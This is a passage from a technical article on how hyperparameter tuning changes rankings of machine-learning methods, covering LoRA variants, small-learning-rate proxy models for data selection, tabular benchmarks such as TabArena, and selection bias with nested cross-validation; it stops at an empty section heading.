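G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first term is zero. PiSSA initialises both matrices from the largest singular values of W and their singular vectors, so the same learning rate tends to change the weights more.

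Lee and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue at the start of training for the five variants that change the starting values. The table shows typical results for one type of matrix in Qwen3-0.6B, relative to plain LoRA.

| Variant | Curvature at the start | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
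| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | about 18 times lower |

The order is roughly what the theory predicts, but the proportions match well only for PiSSA and Init[AB]. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA again started with much higher curvature than LoRA, but its best learning rate was only 1.8 to 3.2 times lower, depending on the batch size. An exact match would be surprising, because curvature can change during training and the AdamW optimiser rescales each update.

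Initial curvature helps to predict the learning rate at which a variant performs best, but not necessarily the one at which its training diverges. When Llama-2-7B was trained on maths at rank 128 with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0011, LoRA scored zero and PiSSA still scored 27.83. If higher curvature also lowered the learning rate at which training diverges, PiSSA should have failed first.

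The account also leaves out DoRA and the other variants that start from the same point as LoRA. Their curvature may diverge from LoRA's later in training, but Lee and colleagues did not measure this.

The estimate is still useful for planning a search. It takes about ten minutes per layer on one graphics processor, and the variants that needed a higher or lower learning rate than LoRA were mostly the same across models and tasks. A researcher could therefore start PiSSA's search range lower than LoRA's, so that both ranges are similarly likely to include the best rate for their method.

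### Choosing data with small models

Comparisons of training data have the same problem, because the best learning rate also depends on the dataset. Developers of large language models choose which sources to use, how strictly to filter them and how much repeated text to remove. A set of these choices is called a data recipe. Training a large model on every candidate recipe would be too expensive, so developers usually train a small proxy model on each one and pick the recipe with the best score.

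The proxies normally all run under the same settings. However, another team often tunes the training of the large model for the chosen data. Wang and colleagues argue that the goal should therefore be the recipe D that gives the lowest loss after tuning:

best recipe = the D that minimises min over λ of L(D, λ)

L(D, λ) is the validation loss of the large model after training on dataset D with settings λ. The usual procedure trains a small model on each dataset with the same settings λ₀ and picks the dataset that gives the lowest loss. That dataset may not be the best one for the large model, either because the small model differs in size or because λ₀ suits some datasets better than others. The second problem disappears if the large model will be trained with λ₀ whatever the dataset, and the argument for identical settings still holds in that case.

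Wang and colleagues built 23 data recipes. Ten were mixtures from the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and three were existing web datasets. Six combined text that a filter had rated better with text it had rated worse, in different proportions. The other four were versions of a dataset called DCLM with stricter removal of repeated text.

Their simplest example compares the original DCLM dataset with one of its more strictly filtered versions. The original filter discarded a document if repeated five-word phrases made up more than 15% of its characters. The stricter filter lowered this limit to 8%, with similar changes for longer phrases. They trained GPT2-Small, which has 125 million parameters, on both datasets at two similar learning rates near the optimum, with three random seeds per setting. The original dataset gave better results at the lower rate and the stricter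 version gave better results at the higher one, in both validation loss and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

They suggest that the looser filter favours smaller learning rates, though the experiment does not test why.

In a second example, Pythia-1B was trained on the six filtered mixtures at a learning rate of 0.003, and the mixture in which 70% of the text was higher-rated seemed best. When the learning rate was tuned for each mixture, the 70% mixture had a validation loss more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture. Mixtures with more higher-rated text needed higher learning rates, so the shared rate of 0.003 made them look better than they were.

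### Why the ranking of datasets can flip

A single training step is enough to show how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, g_val the gradient of the validation loss, and H the Hessian of the validation loss. After one step with learning rate η, the validation loss changes by approximately

−ηa + ½η²b, with a = g_val · g and b = gᵀHg

Here a measures how well the step initially reduces the validation loss, and the curvature term b measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. At a small learning rate, η² is tiny, so the dataset with the larger a reduces the loss more. At higher rates, the dataset with the smaller b can reduce it more.

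In an invented example, dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 4.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0088 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.050 | −0.070 | B |
| Best for each (A 0.1, B 0.225) | −0.050 | −0.101 | B |

The curves cross at η = 2 × (1 − 0.9)/(10 − 4), or about 0.033. Below that rate A looks better, and above it B does.

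The last row shows a limit of this argument. The best possible reduction in one step is a²/2b, which depends on curvature as well as on a. In this example, A ranks first at the small learning rate, although B is better after tuning. The one-step expansion explains why rankings change with the learning rate, but other evidence is needed to establish that the ranking at a small rate is the right one.

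### A very small learning rate as a substitute

Wang and colleagues propose training every small proxy model at a very low learning rate, between 0.000001 and 0.00001. Ordinary rates for their proxies were 0.0003 or 0.001. The proxies learn slowly at such low rates and score poorly, but their scores are used only to rank the data recipes. The method needs one run per recipe, whereas tuning each proxy would need many.

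To test it, they tuned larger models separately for each recipe. The grid had six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decays, or 72 possible settings per recipe. They measured agreement by the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For n recipes it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a recipe's places in the two rankings.

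With GPT2-Large as the larger model, correlations were below 0.75 when proxies used their ordinary learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three types of proxy when the learning rate was below 0.0001. The correlation between GPT2-Small and a tuned Pythia-1B was above 0.95. The learning rate for that result is 0.00001 in the paper's introduction but 0.000001 in the caption of the chart that illustrates it. A separate comparison also found a strong correlation between GPT2-Small at a learning rate of 0.000001 and the same model after tuning.

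The inconsistency probably matters little, since a wide range of small learning rates worked well. With Pythia-70M as the proxy, learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000001 both gave correlations above 0.95 after about 3,000 of 11,000 training steps, so training could be stopped early. The correlation stayed above 0.90 when the proxies' batch size or weight decay was changed, as long as the learning rate was small.

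With 23 recipes, a correlation of 0.95 means that a recipe's rank is typically off by about two places, compared with nearly five at 0.75. Close competitors may therefore end up in the wrong order, so it is worth testing the top few recipes on a larger model. Even that may not be enough if the proxy was trained at an ordinary learning rate. Wang and colleagues found that choosing only among such a proxy's top few recipes could raise validation loss by more than 0.25.

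They also investigated why small learning rates might work. They summed the term a over the first 2,000 steps of proxy training and compared the totals with the losses of the tuned GPT2-Large. The correlation was about 0.88, even at higher learning rates, where the correlation based on the proxy's own loss fell below 0.4. This suggests that a carries reliable information about the datasets, and that the effects of larger steps obscure it in the proxy's loss. They think a reflects how closely the training data resemble the validation data, and that this resemblance also limits how well a tuned model can do.

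### What the proof covers

Wang and colleagues prove a version of the result for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. As such a network gets wider, its best achievable validation loss on a dataset approaches a fixed limit. They show that if the network is wide enough, training is long enough and the learning rate is small enough, two datasets will rank in the order of these limits.

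The proof bounds the distance between the actual loss and the limit. Part of that distance comes from the network's finite width and shrinks as the network gets wider. Another part comes from noise in the training steps and shrinks as the learning rate falls. The rest comes from stopping before training has converged and shrinks as the number of steps grows. Once the total distance for each dataset is less than a third of the gap between the two limits, the actual losses must be in the same order as the limits.

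The theorem is hard to apply to the proposed method because it requires a learning rate of at least c/T, where T is the number of steps and c is a constant, so that the model has time to fit the data. In practice the proxies run at rates too low to get near convergence, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in calling such rates impractical for full training. The theorem also assumes squared error, labels without noise and a target that an infinitely wide network can fit exactly. It shows that the idea is sound in a simple setting, but the evidence for using it on language models comes mainly from the experiments.

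Those experiments covered larger models, with up to a billion parameters, that saw each piece of text once. Wang and colleagues leave repeated data and changes in the data during training to future work. The learning rate also can't be too small, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away changes below about 0.0000001 in a weight near 1. The recommended rates are above that level.

The main test may also have been easier than some real decisions. Ten of the 23 recipes came from the Pile, and the main score was loss on the Pile's validation text. If recipes from different sources had very different losses, a proxy could reach a high overall correlation while still misranking similar recipes.

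### Small learning rates do not suit every comparison

The substitute is also a shared default, so it works only if it preserves the order of the variants. The LoRA experiments show that it can fail to do this when the variants are fine-tuning methods. At a learning rate of 0.000002, PiSSA scored 38.13 on Qwen3-0.6B and LoRA scored 21.48, but the two methods tie after tuning.

At such a low learning rate, the score mainly reflects how far each method has progressed in training, and PiSSA progresses faster because of its starting values. Datasets compared on the same proxy model avoid this bias because they share its architecture and starting weights. Researchers comparing fine-tuning methods still need to tune each one.

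### Why a grid was enough

Neither study needed Bayesian optimisation, because the learning rate had much more effect than the other hyperparameters. Lee and colleagues tried four learning rates for every factor of ten, so if a method's best rate lies within the range, at least one of the rates they tried is within a factor of 1.33 of it. Scores change fairly little near the best rate, so missing it by that much lowers the score only slightly. On Gemma-3-1B, for example, LoRA scored 19.73, 20.46 and 19.83 at three neighbouring rates.

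A Bayesian search might have found the peak in fewer runs. But grid runs can all go in parallel, and they show the whole curve for each method, including whether its peak lies at the edge of the range. Without the full curves, the reversal between PiSSA and LoRA would have been much harder to see.

The spacing has to suit the curves, however, since a coarse grid can miss a narrow peak, as can happen with Mamba and Hyena.

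Grids also require many more training runs as the number of hyperparameters grows. Twelve learning rates and three batch sizes make 36 settings per method, and two more hyperparameters with five values each would raise this to 900. Lee and colleagues left out variants with several architectural choices of their own because the search space would have grown too quickly. A fair test of those variants would be a better use for Bayesian optimisation.

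## Default and tuned rankings across many tabular datasets

The earlier cases compare too few variants on too few datasets to show how often tuning changes a ranking. Benchmarks for prediction from tables, such as estimating credit risk from a row of account data, provide broader evidence because they score the same methods at default and tuned settings on dozens of datasets. In these benchmarks, tuning often changes the order of the top methods but seldom moves a weak method to first place.

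Each method here uses its own default settings, taken from its software library or its authors, so these studies do not strictly compare methods under shared defaults. The main studies tuned with grid or random search rather than Bayesian optimisation.

### Support vector machines and forests in 2017

Bagnall and Cawley (2017), in *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation*, compared classifiers on 121 public datasets. They split each dataset at random into training and test parts 30 times and averaged the test accuracy. The defaults came from WEKA, a widely used machine-learning package.

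Bagnall and Cawley's clearest reversal involved two versions of the support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary. A linear kernel gives a flat boundary, and a radial basis function (RBF) kernel allows a curved one. With suitable hyperparameters, the RBF version can closely approximate the linear one, so it should not do much worse. But at WEKA's defaults, the linear version won on 101 datasets, lost on 12 and tied on 8, with an average lead of just over 12 points. When they tuned both by ten-fold cross-validation on the training data, the RBF version won on 77 datasets and led by an average of 2.8 points.

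Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for the linear kernel and 16.5 for the RBF kernel. The tunability identity gives a default gap of −2.8 − (1.8 − 16.5) = 11.9 points, close to the gap Bagnall and Cawley reported. The search tried 625 settings for the RBF kernel and only 25 for the linear one. They admit that this favoured RBF, but the linear kernel had only one hyperparameter and the 25 values covered a very wide range, so more trials would probably have helped it little.

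Forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, also did worse with WEKA's defaults. With the default of ten trees, a random forest beat the tuned RBF support vector machine on only 31 datasets. With 200 trees, the two did not differ significantly. Rotation forest, which transforms groups of features before growing each tree, roughly matched the tuned support vector machine with ten trees. With 50 or more trees, it beat the support vector machine on about 65% of datasets. Bagnall and Cawley think the poor default explains why researchers had largely ignored rotation forest.

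At the defaults, logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, significantly outperformed the RBF support vector machine and matched the random forest. The support vector machine and random forest both beat it once they were tuned, but Bagnall and Cawley left logistic regression at its default, so this comparison was not quite fair either. Still, tuning improved the RBF support vector machine by 16.5 points, far more than the 1.2 points that separated it from rotation forest when both were tuned.

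### Three entries per method in TabArena

The main evidence today comes from a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, with between 748 and 150,000 rows each. They launched the benchmark with 16 methods, most of which have three entries:

- The default entry uses one fixed setting on every dataset.
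- The tuned entry tries the default and 200 random settings, and keeps the one with the best validation score.
- The tuned and ensembled entry makes a weighted combination of the predictions from several of those settings.

Two layers of cross-validation keep tuning separate from testing. The outer layer is three-fold, repeated ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones. Within each outer training set, eight-fold cross-validation scores every hyperparameter setting. The eight models from the chosen setting then predict the test data together, so for most methods even the default entry is a small ensemble. When Erickson and colleagues replaced the inner cross-validation with a single validation set, every method's performance looked worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of methods that already use ensembling.

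TabArena ranks entries by Elo rating, as in chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points to winning 91%. The default random forest has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

### Which methods change places

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the leaderboard's ratings for 99 entries in a report dated October 2026. The table below shows six of the methods. CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are versions of gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. RealMLP, TabM and ModernNCA are neural networks. Of the 51 datasets, 13 are for regression, which means predicting a number, and 38 are for classification.

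| Method | Regression: default | Tuned | Ensembled | Classification: default | Tuned | Ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,409 | 1,497 | 1,521 | 1,377 | 1,391 | 1,400 |
| TabM | 1,300 | 1,401 | 1,476 | 1,302 | 1,394 | 1,441 |
| ModernNCA | 1,299 | 1,398 | 1,559 | 1,246 | 1,351 | 1,349 |
| RealMLP | 1,239 | 1,577 | 1,670 | 1,233 | 1,395 | 1,464 |
| LightGBM | 1,233 | 1,451 | 1,515 | 1,185 | 1,375 | 1,416 |
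| XGBoost | 1,212 | 1,422 | 1,444 | 1,225 | 1,340 | 1,365 |

With default hyperparameters, CatBoost leads this group on both regression and classification. On regression, it starts 170 points ahead of RealMLP but finishes 80 points behind, because tuning adds 338 points to RealMLP's rating and only 88 to CatBoost's. On classification, tuning erases CatBoost's lead and puts RealMLP, TabM and CatBoost within four points of each other. Tuning reverses the order of 7 of the 15 pairs on regression and 6 of the 15 on classification, though three of the classification reversals are between these nearly tied models. The regression ratings are uncertain by roughly 40 to 120 points because they rest on so few datasets.

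The lower positions are more stable. Even a tuned random forest is rated below all six methods at their defaults. In the 2025 results, linear models and nearest neighbours took the last two places among the tunable methods, whether default, tuned or ensembled.

Ensembling can reverse a ranking that tuning has already reversed. In the 2025 results for all 51 datasets, RealMLP led LightGBM by 40 points at the defaults, trailed by 101 after tuning and led by 37 after ensembling. CatBoost was first at the defaults and after tuning, but it gained only 14 points from ensembling and dropped to fourth. Erickson and colleagues argue that comparisons misrepresent peak performance unless they include ensembling. However, RealMLP took about 20 times as long to predict each row when ensembled. Even at their peak, the best neural networks and the best boosted trees did not differ significantly.

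RealMLP has also improved between editions. When tuned, it trailed CatBoost by 126 Elo points in 2025, but *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists it ahead by 1,401 to 1,382 across all 51 datasets. Elo ratings depend partly on the other entries, but RealMLP's listed training time has also fallen by more than half, so the maintainers may have rerun it with changed code or hardware. RealMLP's search space came from its authors, one of whom helps run TabArena, while CatBoost's came from earlier work and the maintainers. A difference in expertise could therefore account for some of the gap.

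None of this affects first place any more, because the top entries in October 2026 were untuned foundation models. These are pretrained on many other tables and use a new table's labelled rows to predict its unlabelled ones. Kumo-Tabular led on regression with 2,395 points and LimiX-2 on classification with 1,929, both well ahead of the best ensembles in the table above.

### Tune one method or try another?

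McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, questioned how much the choice between neural networks and boosted trees matters. They ran 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets, with ten train/test splits per dataset and up to 30 hyperparameter settings per algorithm. For each dataset, they measured the gap between the best neural network and the best boosted-tree method, both with default hyperparameters. They compared this gap with the improvement from tuning CatBoost alone with 30 rounds of random search.

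On about a third of the datasets, tuning CatBoost improved results more than choosing the best model family did. This supports the paper's advice to try simple baselines and then tune CatBoost lightly before testing many other methods. But the choice of family mattered more on the other two-thirds, so the finding does not support the stronger claim that tuning usually matters more than the model.

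We cannot tell from this result how often tuning would reverse the ranking of the two families, because that also depends on how much the best neural network improves with tuning.

CatBoost's small average gain on TabArena does not necessarily contradict this advice, because the two studies used different datasets and measures. Even a small gain can exceed the gap between families on datasets where that gap is close to zero.

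### Software defects and the choice of test

How much a method gains from tuning can also depend on how researchers test it. In *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios*, Rakha, Miranskyy and da Costa (2025) tuned 28 algorithms that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They used 53 datasets, two tuners (grid search and random search) and five performance measures.

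In one scenario, the training and validation data came from the same version of the software. In the other, the researchers tuned on earlier versions and tested on a new one. Tuning helped significantly more in the same-version scenario on four of the five measures. For up to 22 of the 28 algorithms, the gain from tuning differed between scenarios by a significant and non-negligible amount. These differences tended to be larger on small datasets.

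Part of the same-version advantage may be selection bias, because the same-version scenario never tests the chosen model on unseen data. The cross-version test is also harder, since software changes between releases and the best settings for old code may not suit new code. Tuning may therefore raise an algorithm's rank in one scenario and leave it unchanged in the other.

Tuning can make performance worse. Rakha and colleagues cite earlier work by Fu and colleagues, who found that tuning brought modest improvements on new versions and warned that it could have a negative effect. A setting that performs best on validation data may do worse than the default on test data because of noise and selection.

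### Tuned newcomers and an untuned baseline

A recent example comes from relational databases, which contain several linked tables. According to *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, the developers of RelGNN and RelGT tuned these newer architectures for each task but compared them with published scores for an untuned GraphSAGE, an older graph network. Both architectures appeared to beat GraphSAGE in these comparisons. The paper introduces RelArena-α, a benchmark that reruns the methods on 21 tasks with a standard tuning procedure.

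| Elo rating | From the methods' own papers | Rerun with standard tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RelGNN | 1,949 | 1,503 |
| RelGT | 1,806 | 1,605 |
| GraphSAGE | 1,691 | 1,714 |

The order reverses completely, but tuning the GraphSAGE baseline accounts for little of the change. GraphSAGE gains only 23 points, while RelGNN loses 446 and RelGT loses 201. RelGNN's published settings vary along nine dimensions, with more than 25,000 possible combinations, and the rerun tried ten. The benchmark's developers also had to reimplement RelGNN because its training code was not public. They acknowledge that their tuning budget may have been too small for RelGNN and that differences in the code may have contributed to its drop.

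RelArena-α shows that RelGNN's published lead depends on tuning or code that outsiders cannot reproduce, but it does not establish that GraphSAGE is the better architecture. The comparison with RelGT is even less certain, because its interval overlaps GraphSAGE's and the rerun used a single random seed. Most of RelArena-α's developers work for Prior Labs, whose model ranks first among those with standard tuning, but none of the three methods compared here belongs to the company.

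Tuning also lowered some test scores in the benchmark. GraphSAGE improved on 14 of the 21 tasks but got worse on six, and RelGNN improved on 15 but got worse on four.

### What predicts a reversal

As the tunability identity implies, reversals are likeliest between methods that differ in tunability but score about the same at their best.

*To tune or not to tune?* (2021) tested 500 settings per algorithm on 200 datasets and found that support vector machines, gradient boosting and Extra Trees (a more randomised kind of forest) were the most tunable, while decision trees and random forests were the least. It measured tunability as the standard deviation of the improvement across datasets, which reflects how much the benefit of tuning varies and could miss a large gain that was the same on every dataset. Still, the results for support vector machines and random forests agree with those of Probst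 and colleagues.

TabArena's 2025 results fit part of this pattern. Extra Trees trailed random forests by 30 points at the defaults and led by 48 after tuning. But the gains from tuning differed greatly among the gradient-boosting methods, with 244 points for LightGBM, 180 for XGBoost and only 43 for CatBoost. A method's family is therefore not enough to predict how much tuning will help, because much depends on the implementation and its defaults.

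Excluding TabPFNv2, whose rating includes filled-in scores for datasets it could not handle, the same results cover 13 tunable methods, which form 78 pairs. Tuning reversed seven of these pairs, all among the 17 whose default ratings were less than 100 points apart. In the latest regression results, however, RealMLP overcame a much larger deficit against CatBoost, so a wide gap makes a reversal less likely but does not rule it out.

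When two models are very close, their order can also reverse for no lasting reason. On classification, *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists TabM 66 points behind CatBoost at the defaults but seven points ahead when both are tuned. By October, the tuned lead was under three points. These results show that tuning takes TabM from a clear deficit to a tie, but not which tuned model is better.

### The case for pre-tuned defaults

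Tuning changes less when the defaults already suit most datasets. To find such defaults for RealMLP, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the researchers behind *Better by Default* (2024) tuned one set of hyperparameters for each method and type of task on 118 datasets, then tested it on 90 others. For the three boosted-tree methods, the new defaults beat the library defaults but on average did not match tuning on each dataset separately. Trying several methods at their new defaults and keeping the best gave a better balance of accuracy and time than tuning one method.

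Users may lose little by keeping a good default, as with CatBoost. In the TabPFN-3.5 tables, tuning raises CatBoost's score from 1,355 to 1,382 points, so the tuned version should beat the default in about 54% of comparisons. Tuning also raises training time from about 6 seconds to 1,346 seconds per thousand rows.

Pre-tuned defaults also make a quick comparison fairer, provided every method has them. Bagnall and Cawley suggested a penalty of 256 and a kernel width parameter of 0.25 for the RBF support vector machine, instead of WEKA's defaults of 1 and 0.01. A researcher who used their values would at least avoid comparing a new method with an unusually weak baseline.

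However, tuning can still improve on a pre-tuned default when different datasets need different settings. This may be why RealMLP, whose inventors tuned its defaults on many datasets, still gained more from tuning than the other five methods on TabArena's regression tasks. Pre-tuning a default makes ranking reversals less likely only if it makes the remaining gains smaller or more equal across methods.

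### Average rankings and single datasets

Tuning can change which model wins on individual datasets without changing the average ranks. Suppose model A beats model B on 60 of 100 datasets both before and after tuning, with no ties. The winner could still have changed on up to 80 datasets, 40 that A won before tuning and 40 that B won.

Conversely, one method can overtake another on average by improving greatly on a few datasets. Elo ratings limit this effect because they are based on wins regardless of margin, but they still don't show which datasets have a new winner.

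In Bagnall and Cawley's comparison, the RBF kernel won on 77 datasets after tuning, but at the defaults it had won on only 12 and tied on 8. The linear kernel had therefore been ahead on at least 77 − 12 − 8 = 57 of the datasets that the RBF kernel won after tuning. The average ranking changed in this comparison because the winner reversed on nearly half of the datasets.

Even a stable average ranking may poorly predict which algorithm will do best on a particular dataset. On the 98 datasets where McElfresh and colleagues could compare all their algorithms, nearly every algorithm came first on at least one dataset and last on another.

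Bagnall and Cawley tested how well an overall ranking guides individual choices. Tuned rotation forest had higher average accuracy over the 30 splits than the tuned support vector machine on 75 datasets, and lower on 35. But always choosing rotation forest would have picked the better method on only 52% of the individual splits. Choosing the method with the higher cross-validated accuracy on the training data raised this to 64%.

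## How noise and selection limit a tuned comparison

Running a separate search for each variant removes the bias of a shared default, but tuned scores still depend partly on luck. The random seed and data split move every score up or down, and the search keeps whichever setting scored highest. Another team could follow the same protocol correctly and get a different ranking.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models for *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, mainly to find out what happens when researchers choose hyperparameters by their test scores. Their results also show how much a comparison varies between repeats when researchers don't tune on the test set.

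### Thirty repeats of the same comparison

The experiment compared eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. MNIST-1D consists of short artificial signals and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. The other three are language tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each architecture on each benchmark, Fregonara and his co-authors repeated these steps 30 times:

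1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 hyperparameter settings at random.
3. Train a model with each setting and score it on both the validation and the test set.
4. Note which setting has the best validation score and which has the best test score.

| Benchmark | Pairs that change order when the honest comparison is repeated (of 28) | Models that overtake a rival if only they tune on the test set (of 8) | Models that overtake a rival if all tune on the test set (of 8) |
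|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 5.07 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.48 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 5.18 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 7.21 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 3.98 | 4 | 1 |

The first column of results involves no test-set tuning. The eight architectures form 28 pairs, and on MRPC about a quarter of those pairs changed order between one repeat and the next. Most published comparisons are equivalent to a single repeat. The figures may be somewhat high, because each architecture appears to have had its own random splits. Testing all eight on the same examples would have removed some of the variation.

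For the other two columns, Fregonara and colleagues averaged each architecture's accuracy over the 30 repeats. When one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. This setup resembles the comparisons in metric-learning papers that tuned a new loss on test accuracy and copied the baseline.

When every model was tuned on the test set, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the rankings, and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Both swaps were between models with nearly equal scores. On MRPC, for example, the two models differed by 0.30 points, while the standard deviation between repeats was about 1.3.

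Tuning on the test set raised scores by between 0.08 and 2.81 points on average, but the gains were similar within each benchmark. On MRPC, for example, all eight gains were between 0.99 and 1.58 points. As with tunability, two models can change order only if their gains differ.

However, the order was less stable in individual repeats than in the averages. Within a single repeat, switching every model from validation to test-set tuning reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 pairs, depending on the benchmark. A single run of the comparison could therefore have produced a different order.

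CIFAR-10 is a weak test of whether tuning on the test set changes the ranking of architectures. Their accuracies ranged from 92.3% to 95.4%, and the tuning added at most 0.18 points, so most of them were too far apart to change rank. The benchmark is more useful for showing that the gains did not carry over to new images. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images, settings chosen on the test set averaged 86.12% accuracy, compared with 86.16% for settings chosen on validation data.

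The study used only random search. Fregonara and colleagues warn that Bayesian optimisation and other methods that learn from earlier trials could overfit the test set more.

### Why the best of many noisy trials looks too good

Suppose that K settings all have the same true score μ, and that each measured score adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The search reports the highest of the K scores. On average it is

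μ + a_K σ

where a_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. With a true accuracy of 80%, the result is:

| Trials | a_K | Average best score, σ = 1 | Average best score, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.5 | 85.0 |

The excess is proportional to the noise and grows with the number of trials, though more and more slowly. After 30 trials each, a variant with σ = 2 appears to lead an equally good variant with σ = 1 by two points. If both have σ = 1, a variant that gets 100 trials appears to lead an equally good one that gets ten by one point.

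The best result of a search will also almost always look better than it really is. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) points out that if each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the best of K looks better than the truth is 1 − (1/2)^K. For ten independent estimates, that is 99.9%.

Much of the noise comes from the limited number of test examples. A model with true accuracy p, tested on n independent examples, has a measured accuracy with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is 1.8 percentage points for 500 examples and 0.9 for 2,000. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) reports that this formula closely matched the variation from resampling the data in three classification tasks.

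Real searches usually produce a smaller excess than the table suggests. Some settings are truly better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. All the settings are also scored on the same validation examples, so an unusually hard set lowers every score without changing which is highest.

### Nested cross-validation

Scoring the chosen setting on fresh test data removes the excess that selection adds to the reported score. When data are scarce, researchers may not want to set aside a large test set, and may be tempted to report the cross-validated score that the search maximised.

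Varma and Simon showed that the cross-validated error of the best hyperparameter setting can be well below the true error. They generated datasets of 40 samples, split evenly between two classes, with 6,000 random features. Since the features carried no information about the classes, no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They used 10-fold cross-validation to tune the one hyperparameter of a shrunken centroids classifier. The best setting's cross-validated error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine with two tuned hyperparameters, the average was 41.7%.

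Nested cross-validation avoids the problem by putting the whole search inside another round of cross-validation:

1. Split the data into k outer parts and hold one out.
2. Run the full hyperparameter search on the remaining data, scoring each trial by cross-validation within those data.
3. Train the variant with the best setting on all the remaining data.
4. Score it on the part held out in step 1, which had no influence on the search.
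5. Repeat with each of the other outer parts held out, and average the k scores.

The search may choose a different setting for each outer part, so the average measures how well the variant performs together with its search, which is what a tuned comparison needs. Someone who wants a model to use afterwards runs the search once more on all the data.

On the random datasets, this procedure gave shrunken centroids an average error of 54.2%. The overestimate is more likely to come from holding out one sample at a time than from training on 39 samples instead of 40, which is Varma and Simon's explanation. One more sample of random data could not have lowered the error, but holding one out left 19 samples of its class and 20 of the other, which tilts a classifier slightly towards the wrong answer.

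According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Varma and Simon's procedure is the same as one the statistician Stone had already described. Their contribution was to measure how large the bias can be without it.

The drawback is the number of training runs. With five outer parts, 50 trials and five inner folds, one variant needs 5 × (50 × 5 + 1) = 1,255 runs. Four variants need 5,020, about five times the 1,000 runs of an ordinary cross-validated search. This is practical for small models on tabular data but rarely for large neural networks, which are usually evaluated on a single held-out test set instead.

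### When the excess favours one variant

Test-set tuning left the rankings mostly intact in the 36,000-model experiment, but selection bias does not always affect models equally. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) used 13 fairly small datasets and found cases in which this bias made comparisons misleading.

In one experiment they tuned two versions of kernel ridge regression, a close relative of the support vector machine. The simpler version has one scale for all the input features, while the flexible version has a separate scale for each. Setting all those scales equal gives the simpler version, so the flexible version cannot do worse with its best settings.

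On eight of the 13 datasets, however, the flexible version had the better cross-validated score but the higher test error. The gap was widest on a set of heart-disease records with 13 features, where the search had to set 14 hyperparameters for the flexible version and two for the simpler one. The flexible version had a lower cross-validated error (a sum of squares of 37.0, against 42.6) but misclassified more of the test cases (22.8%, against 16.7%). A researcher who relied on the search's scores would have picked the wrong version. With so many hyperparameters and only 170 training examples, the search could more easily fit chance patterns in the data.

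Cawley and Talbot also studied a shortcut that was then common on these datasets. Each dataset came with up to 100 training and test splits. Researchers tuned on only the first five and used the median of the five settings for every split. Some of the data used for tuning then reappeared as test data. The median was also steadier than the result of any one search, so the scores did not reflect the errors that a normal search would make.

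With a separate search on every split, three similar classifiers were effectively tied, at average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. When only kernel ridge regression used the shortcut, its average rank improved to 1.23 and the others' worsened to 2.38, a statistically significant but entirely spurious difference.

The comparison was unfair even when all three classifiers used the shortcut, because on five of the 13 datasets it helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than it helped the Gaussian process classifier. In a further experiment, Cawley and Talbot made the search for kernel ridge regression noisier by scoring each setting on fewer validation splits. Its rank got worse under the proper protocol, as it should, but this did not show under the shortcut.

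These results seem to conflict with the stable rankings found when every model was tuned on the test set. The difference probably arises because Fregonara and colleagues tuned the same hyperparameters, over the same ranges and for the same number of trials, for all eight architectures in a benchmark, whereas the settings for kernel ridge regression and the Gaussian process classifier were chosen by different criteria that were not equally noisy. A comparison between variants with very different search spaces is closer to the kernel ridge and Gaussian process case, so it has a greater need for data not used in the search.

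### How often one variant beats another

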